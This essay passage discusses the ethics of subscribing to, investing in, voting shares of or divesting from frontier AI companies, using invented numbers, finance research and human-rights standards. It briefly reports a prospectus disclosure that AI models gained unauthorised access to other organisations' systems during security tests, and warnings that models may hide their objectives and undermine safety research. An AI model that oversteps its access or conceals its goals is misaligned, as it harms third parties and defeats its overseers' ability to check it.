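The strongest defence of ordinary users starts with why they use the product. Someone who subscribes for help with homework or with writing letters in a second language is doing something good. They don't share the leaders' aims, and the release would be just as useful to the leaders without this subscriber. The $240 they pay each year is less than one part in 200 million of OpenAI's revenue. If they cancel, they lose a real benefit and almost certainly change nothing.

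Critics can reply that a tiny share of an enormous danger may still be large. Suppose the 40 million subscriptions to the invented company pay for enough extra development to raise the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That is eight million expected deaths, or one for every five subscribers. Hardly anyone would think help with homework justified that. They can also point out that many people could do the same tasks with a smaller model that adds little to the race.

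Dividing the deaths equally assumes that each subscription has the average effect, which Kagan's critics deny. The figure of 0.1 points could also be far too high. A rival might gain whatever influence the company lost, and the extra development might prevent deaths by improving medicine or safety. But these replies concern whether the company's income makes the world more dangerous. If it does, the small size of a subscription is a poor defence, because so many people are at risk.

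A subscriber with no settled view about AI risk can reasonably treat the subscription like any other purchase. But a subscriber who is convinced that the company's releases are reckless, and that its income speeds them up, believes they are helping to fund something terrible. They should cancel unless they do a great deal of good with the product, as an AI safety researcher might by using a leading model to find its flaws.

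### Offsetting a subscription

Some worried subscribers might prefer to keep the product and donate to AI safety, much as airline passengers pay to offset their carbon emissions. Suppose again that the company's subscriptions, which bring in $9.6 billion a year, raise the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, and that charities spend $500 million a year on safety work that lowers it by the same amount. A dollar of safety work then does about 19 times as much good as a dollar of subscriptions does harm, so a subscriber could offset $240 in subscription fees by donating $12.50. If an extra donation is only a tenth as effective as the average one, the donation would need to be $125.

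These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Donations might also do harm, since better safeguards can make leaders more willing to release a model. A donor could reduce that danger by supporting independent testing or campaigns for regulation.

Offsetting extinction risk with a donation is easier to defend than offsetting help with a burglary, though some people will think that even a donation that works can't make up for helping with a wrong. Extinction would threaten the same people whatever caused it, so if the subscriber raises everyone's risk slightly and lowers it by more, everyone is safer than if the subscriber had done neither. By contrast, a man who lends tools to a burglar and then pays for better locks in another street does nothing for the people who were robbed.

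However, the subscriber could donate without subscribing, which would be safer still. Gardner would therefore say that the donation doesn't justify the subscription, just as giving to a hospital wouldn't justify the arms dealer's sales. The donation would be a better justification if it were connected to the subscription, for instance if the subscriber earned the donated money by using the product.

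### Large customers

Suppose a bank pays the invented company $60 million a year, as much as 250,000 subscribers pay. The bank can withdraw all of that money with a single decision, and its managers can tell the company why. QuitGPT, by contrast, had to persuade strangers one at a time and never knew how many had cancelled.

They can also negotiate without leaving. The bank could refuse to renew its contract unless the company lets outside experts test each new model, or insist on the right to cancel if the company releases a model that failed its own safety tests. By Young's guides, this power gives the bank a stronger duty to act than any subscriber has. Under United Nations standards on business and human rights, companies should also use their influence over business partners.

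The bank's managers may reply that thousands of staff depend on the product and that a sudden change would harm customers. This is a good reason to give notice before leaving, but it does little to justify doing nothing for years. They could keep a second supplier to make a threat to leave believable. A bank that requires its staff to use the model also can't leave them to decide whether using it is right, because it has taken that choice away.

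Large customers can also push companies toward riskier decisions. The Pentagon used its $200 million contract to press Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the government labelled the company a risk to military supply chains. Anthropic's refusal suggests that a company with many other customers can resist even a very powerful one, but OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that the customer can then find another supplier. A government that depends on a supplier may also be reluctant to regulate it. Marcus already thinks the White House is too close to OpenAI to take serious action.

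Several large customers would be harder to resist. If Anthropic's five biggest customers each made outside testing a condition of their next contract, the company would have to choose between letting the testers in and risking about a quarter of its income. Competition law might limit what rival businesses can agree among themselves, but any one of them could announce its own terms and invite the others to copy them.

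## Investors

At a hypothetical AI company, an early investor's $10 million helped pay for chips and salaries in the first year. A saver also put $500 into an index fund that holds the company's shares, but that money probably went to another shareholder. Both own part of the company, but only the early investor clearly gave it money, so an investor's responsibility depends partly on who received the money.

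### Who gets the money

A company raises money by selling new shares, which is called primary investment. In secondary investment, the buyer pays an existing shareholder and the company gets nothing directly.

When Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, some of the money investors spent on shares went to the company and some went to other shareholders. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic had said in its prospectus that existing shareholders would also sell some of their shares, and that the company would receive none of that money. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Someone who bought 100 new shares in the offering gave Anthropic roughly $8,300. If they sold those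 shares at the closing price, the next buyer paid them about $9,700, and Anthropic received none of it.

| Purchase | Who receives the money | How it might still help the company |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in a private funding round | The company | It can spend the money at once |
| New shares in a stock listing | The company | It can spend the money at once |
| Shares that an early investor sells | The early investor | Early investors take more risks if they expect to find buyers later |
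| Shares bought on the stock exchange | The previous owner | A higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money and pay staff |
| Shares bought by an index fund | Usually the previous owner | The same, although nobody chose the company |

People who buy shares from other investors matter as a group, because few people would have funded an AI company in its first year if they had expected never to be able to sell. But a person who buys a few shares on the exchange years later can't have caused that early investment, and does almost nothing to encourage the next one.

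### Votes, board seats and the next round

Investors have the most influence just before they put in new money. They can then ask for a board seat, regular reports or a veto over some decisions. Afterwards they have only the rights they negotiated and the power to refuse to invest in the next funding round.

Many of Anthropic's investors got little formal control. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million early on, in shares without votes. Amazon and Google also hold non-voting shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders can outvote the public shareholders through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, which they keep even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote that share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.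 The share disappears if the group that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want the company to move faster or slow down, so whether it makes a catastrophe less likely depends almost entirely on the founders.

Refusing to invest again is a serious threat only if the company needs the money. Anthropic had plenty of cash even before it listed. OpenAI, which is losing money and has struggled to complete its latest funding round, is more vulnerable to this threat. An investor who was going to supply a quarter of that round could insist on outside testing of each new model. The demand would be much harder to refuse if other investors made it too.

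Large backers can also have influence without votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave credible, which helped bring back Sam Altman. Backers may not use such influence to make a company more careful.

### Tallinn and Dai

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety research, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also worries about extinction, declined an invitation to join the round, which valued the company at about $1 billion. They discussed their choices publicly in 2025. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so the stake Dai turned down could have grown almost 2,000-fold, before allowing for the new shares issued since.

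Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He argued that well-known AI founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would probably have found venture capital without him. He also thought safety funding is more urgent if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should be worth the most.

Dai declined to invest in Anthropic mainly because he didn't want to signal that the world needed another AI company, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He doubted that it was seeking their oversight, because small investors would have put their money into a pooled fund whose manager held all the votes and was not known for being especially worried about extinction. Dai also thought that owning shares might bias what he thought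 and said about Anthropic.

Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money without him. Other companies founded by former OpenAI staff raised plenty from venture capitalists. But he also thought that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money may have let them be more cautious, which counts in favour of investing but also makes the money harder to replace. An investor can't easily claim both that their money made the company more careful and that it made no difference.

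Tallinn's endorsement may have been harder to replace than his money. One critic claimed that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to such investors helped with early recruitment, but he wasn't sure. Before investing, he took seriously the worry that it would signal his endorsement, and he still didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

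We can use invented numbers to compare these effects. Suppose the early investor at the invented company puts in $10 million, which grows to $500 million, and gives half of the proceeds, $250 million, to safety charities. If they had chosen an ordinary fund that doubled their money, they would have donated $10 million, so investing in the company adds $240 million for safety. Suppose also that if they hadn't invested, others would have supplied $8 million of the $10 million. Their investment then leaves the company with only $2 million more.

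On these assumptions, investing does more good than harm if a dollar of safety work does at least 1/120 as much good as a dollar of AI development does harm. But if the investor's reputation also attracts researchers who are worth $100 million to the company, the company gains $102 million, 50 times as much from the endorsement as from the cash. A dollar of safety work must then do at least 43% as much good as a dollar of development does harm.

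The donations may also come years later, whereas development starts as soon as the company has the money. Tallinn accepted that a policy like his works badly if AI becomes dangerous very soon, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. A stock listing makes selling much easier, although early investors often have to wait some months after the listing before they can sell.

One person in the discussion suggested that investors could fund a company without endorsing it by saying publicly that they did not approve of it. A critic replied that companies tend to exclude investors who criticise them from later funding rounds. Another suggestion was that investors publish specific concerns before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for. That would weaken the endorsement, and an investor who isn't willing to do it should consider why the company wants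 their money.

Dai's worry about bias is the same one that critics raise about employees' shares. Tallinn has continued to speak out, signing a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. But he had funded safety work for many years before he invested, so he was probably less likely than most to change his mind. An investor without that history might more easily believe that their company was the careful one.

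Kutz would hold Tallinn accountable for what Anthropic does, because he chose to fund its plan. For Gardner, Tallinn's purpose matters. Tallinn can say he invested to pay for safety work, while the arms dealer who sold weapons for profit could not claim such a purpose. Unlike a subscriber who donates to offset a subscription, Tallinn also needs the investment to produce the money he gives away. This is a real justification if the donations follow and do enough good, but Dai's refusal does not depend on predicting whether they will.

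Tallinn's argument is stronger for an unknown investor in a later round than for a famous safety donor in the first one. Others would gladly supply the unknown investor's money, but the famous donor also brings a reputation that few others could. Tallinn accepted that the criticism of investors like him has some merit if people should choose as though choosing for everyone in a similar position. Dai didn't rely on this reasoning, because he doubts that people's decisions are linked closely enough for it to apply.

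### What selling shares does

An investor who regrets buying shares can sell them, but someone else then owns them. In *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion, someone who had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta because they didn't want to "invest in the end of humanity" asked whether any AI investment was ethical. Another participant estimated what selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares would do to the company's spending on AI:

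1. Suppose the sale lowers the share price by one cent for a month.
2. Suppose Microsoft's interest rate would rise by two percentage points if its shares fell by $200. A fall of one cent would then raise the rate by 0.0001 points.
3. Microsoft owed about $60 billion, so it would pay an extra $60,000 in a year, or $5,000 in a month.
4. If a tenth of its spending goes on AI, it would spend $500 less on AI.

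Most of these inputs are guesses, and the participant thought the assumed fall in price was probably too large. The effect could even go the other way, because Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued, and a lower price makes buybacks cheaper. Still, the estimate is useful because it shows how many steps lie between a sale of shares and a research budget, compared with only one when an investor buys new shares in a private AI company.

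Finance researchers have reached a similar conclusion about large groups of investors. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in 2021 that ethical investors who refused to hold certain American shares had raised the companies' cost of capital by about 0.0044 percentage points. The cost of capital is the return that a company must offer to attract money. With that increase, a company that raised $10 billion would have to offer investors another $440,000 a year, far too little to change its plans.

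In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, a boycott's effect on the cost of capital depends on how much of investors' wealth the boycotters control, what share of the market the targeted companies make up, and how closely those companies' shares move with other shares. Other investors can buy the unwanted shares, and a tiny discount is enough to persuade them if the shares behave much like others they could own. They calculated that ethical investors would need to control more than 80% of investors' wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. They also found no detectable change when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible firms.

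A boycott of AI companies might have a larger effect than their estimate, because these companies make up much more of the stock market than the companies ethical investors were avoiding. Other investors would have to buy a lot of extra AI shares. But the boycott would still need a very large fraction of the world's money, and most investors show no sign of joining.

The campaign against fossil fuels suggests another way that selling might work. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2022, 1,508 institutions worth $40.43 trillion in total had pledged to sell at least some of their fossil-fuel investments. The $40.43 trillion is the size of the institutions, not the value of what they sold, and some pledged only to give up coal. Kemp and colleagues judge that such campaigns have done little direct financial damage, since the shares mostly pass from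 one investor to another.

But campaigners usually want to make an industry disreputable so that governments will regulate it. Kemp and colleagues think that this partly explains the heavy taxes and advertising limits on tobacco, and that investor campaigns contributed to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Student protests over investments in apartheid South Africa helped push IBM, Ford and General Motors out of the country. In each case, many other people were campaigning for the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the investors achieved.

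An AI investor may therefore achieve more by selling publicly than by selling quietly. A university that sells its AI shares and explains why could influence legislators, even if another fund buys the shares within seconds. It is less clear that stigma will deter other investors. Anthropic's shares rose 17% the day after *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared, although American share indexes hit seven-month lows. The price might have risen further without the statement, but there were still plenty of buyers.

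Some investors sell their shares because they don't want to profit from something terrible. One participant in a discussion of Microsoft shares saw little reason to sell if only outcomes matter, but still felt it was wrong to choose to profit from actions that might destroy humanity. Gardner would not count someone who only profits as complicit, but Smith would hold them accountable for the gain. A shareholder who feels that profiting is wrong could give the gains to people working to reduce the danger, which would do more good than selling the shares and leaving the gains to the next owner.

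### Selling or voting

If selling does so little, investors might do better to keep their shares and vote. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared the two in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), a theoretical study of companies that harm outsiders. They concluded that if most shareholders care at least a little about other people, voting produces the best result for society, while selling does not. If most shareholders are purely selfish, selling works better, though neither usually produces the best result.

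Voting is powerful because a shareholder pays only a small part of the cost of a good decision. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company's shareholders $1 billion and spare other people $3 billion of harm, a net benefit of $2 billion. Someone who owns a millionth of the shares would lose $1,000. If they care about a stranger's dollar only a thousandth as much as their own, they value the net benefit at $2 million, so they should vote for the safeguard if they assume their vote will be decisive. If they sell instead, they should expect a less scrupulous investor to buy the shares and undo much of the effect.

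This argument holds only if ordinary shareholders can win a vote, and Anthropic's can't outvote the founders. Berk and van Binsbergen also recommend that ethical investors use their rights of control, but investors can do this only if they have such rights. Public shareholders could still use a large vote to embarrass the founders, or to guide them if they were divided. A big investor can also privately ask questions that the founders would find awkward to ignore.

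An index fund's manager has to buy the companies in the index but can decide how to vote the fund's shares. Large pension funds and index funds own part of nearly every big company, so they lose money if one company profits by damaging the rest of the economy. Kemp and colleagues call this reasoning Universal Ownership Theory. It gives index fund managers the same financial reason to support safety that pension trustees have.

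### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026, most people could for the first time read a full account, written for investors, of an AI company's dangers. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's prospectus contained 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests.

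Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picked out several more warnings. Anthropic's ability to measure whether its models are safe may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives. The company relies on its models for a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. A catastrophe might also cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay.

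Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of that section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of how much the company worries. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing covered the danger to shareholders in detail but included little about the danger to everyone else. He called for a second prospectus, written for the public.

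The warnings do make ignorance a weaker excuse. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, and that it would not slow down alone. Anyone who bought new shares after reading the prospectus knew roughly what they were funding. On Kutz's account, they are more like the early investor than the saver whose fund buys the shares automatically.

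OpenAI has not given investors a comparable account. It filed confidentially for its own IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which put the company's value at $852 billion. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that Altman later called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and that the listing will not happen before 2027. OpenAI's private investors may know more about its risks than the public does, and so have less excuse for ignoring them.

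### Why extinction doesn't lower the share price

In September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon resigned, reporters asked analysts whether investors cared about the AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said no, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focusing on revenue. The danger might even help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

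Other investors were warier. Paul Kedrosky thought talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would reduce the value of everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of Siebert, worried more about a security failure, and cited a faulty software update that wiped out much of the value of the security company CrowdStrike. These are a few people's opinions, but they fit the strong demand for Anthropic's shares two months later.

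Investors can rationally ignore the risk of extinction when choosing what to buy. Suppose an investor is choosing between AI shares and government bonds and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If that happens, both will be worthless, so the investor only needs to consider which will be worth more if humanity survives. Even a very frightened investor may therefore prefer the shares, so a high share price is no evidence that the company is safe.

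Investors would survive a smaller disaster and could lose money, but no more than they put in, while the company's victims might lose far more. This gives shareholders a reason to accept gambles that are bad for everyone else.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a rule that would make near misses much more expensive. A company would pay

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a minimum amount above zero, *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people, acts as an agent or steals. Suppose an AI agent with a wide range of tasks steals data and causes $50 million of harm. That is three warning signs. If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, the company owes $60 million × 8, or $480 million.

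Under this rule, Malek's ordinary concern about financial losses would give him a reason to care about the behaviour that might lead to a catastrophe. The rule would work best if companies had to insure themselves against the largest awards, since otherwise they could go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. If insurers refused to cover a model, as Anthropic's warning suggests they might, investors would learn something they couldn't learn from the share price.

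### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a more practical way to decide what an investor should do. They distinguish three connections between a business and a harm to people's rights, and apply to risks as well as harm that has already happened.

| Connection | What the business should do | How an investor might have it |
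|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Stop or prevent it, and repair any damage | A controlling owner orders a reckless release |
| Contributing to the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help to repair the damage | A backer refuses to pay the next instalment unless the company launches before its safety tests finish |
| Being directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm | A fund manager owns 1% of a company that releases a reckless model |

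A business with too little influence should try to get more, for instance by working with other investors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how severe the harm is and whether leaving would make things worse. A fund manager who sells to an investor with no interest in safety may reduce the pressure on the company. Still, the longer the manager stays invested, the more progress they should be able to show.

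The UN's human rights office has advised that a bank that knows about a harm and keeps failing to take reasonable steps can go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. By the same reasoning, a fund manager who reads Anthropic's warnings, never asks about them and votes with the leaders every year would become harder to defend over time. Nussbaum similarly objected to Young that people who keep neglecting a duty must eventually be to blame.

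These standards are not law, and they were not designed for a small chance of killing everyone. They apply to businesses, so they place no direct duty on the index-fund saver. But under them, an investor has options besides selling or doing nothing. For example, the early investor at the invented company has access to the founders and could start by asking them what test result would stop a release.

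### Should everyone own a share?

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "open global investment" model, in which private companies would develop advanced AI, people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would set safety rules. He thought wide ownership would be more inclusive than a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and easier to arrange quickly than a new international laboratory, because laws on companies and property already exist.

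Spreading ownership of an AI company across many countries could improve governance. Countries that expect to share the profits have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the leading one. A company with shareholders in a hundred countries may find it harder to serve only one government, and its owners would include more of the people whose lives it puts at risk.

Anthropic's listing shows how wide ownership can give members of the public a share of the profits but no effective say over releases. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for the public. People with no savings were left out of the profits as well.

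Critics reply that selling shares to more people gives more people a reason to want AI development to continue. Suppose a law to slow AI development would halve the value of AI companies, and the index-fund saver has 1% of a $50,000 pension in them. The saver would lose $250, which is a small price for a safer world. If AI companies grew to 30% of the pension, the same law would cost the saver $7,500. Millions of savers might then vote against it, although they would also be among the victims of a catastrophe. Governments that relied on AI shares to pay for pensions would be tempted to oppose it too.

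Dai also objected that the model would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made extinction more likely. Defenders answered that confiscating money from people who followed the rules of the time would be unfair, and that governments could raise taxes on the very largest gains. Such taxes would deal with part of the unfairness, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to continue, because a government that taxes AI profits also depends on them.

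Another supporter suggested that countries buy only existing shares, so that the companies would get no new money to speed up their work. This would reduce the harm from wide ownership, although very large purchases would still raise share prices. It would not give the new owners any control. To have control, they would need votes that the founders could not override, and enough of them would have to fear a catastrophe more than they wanted the profits.
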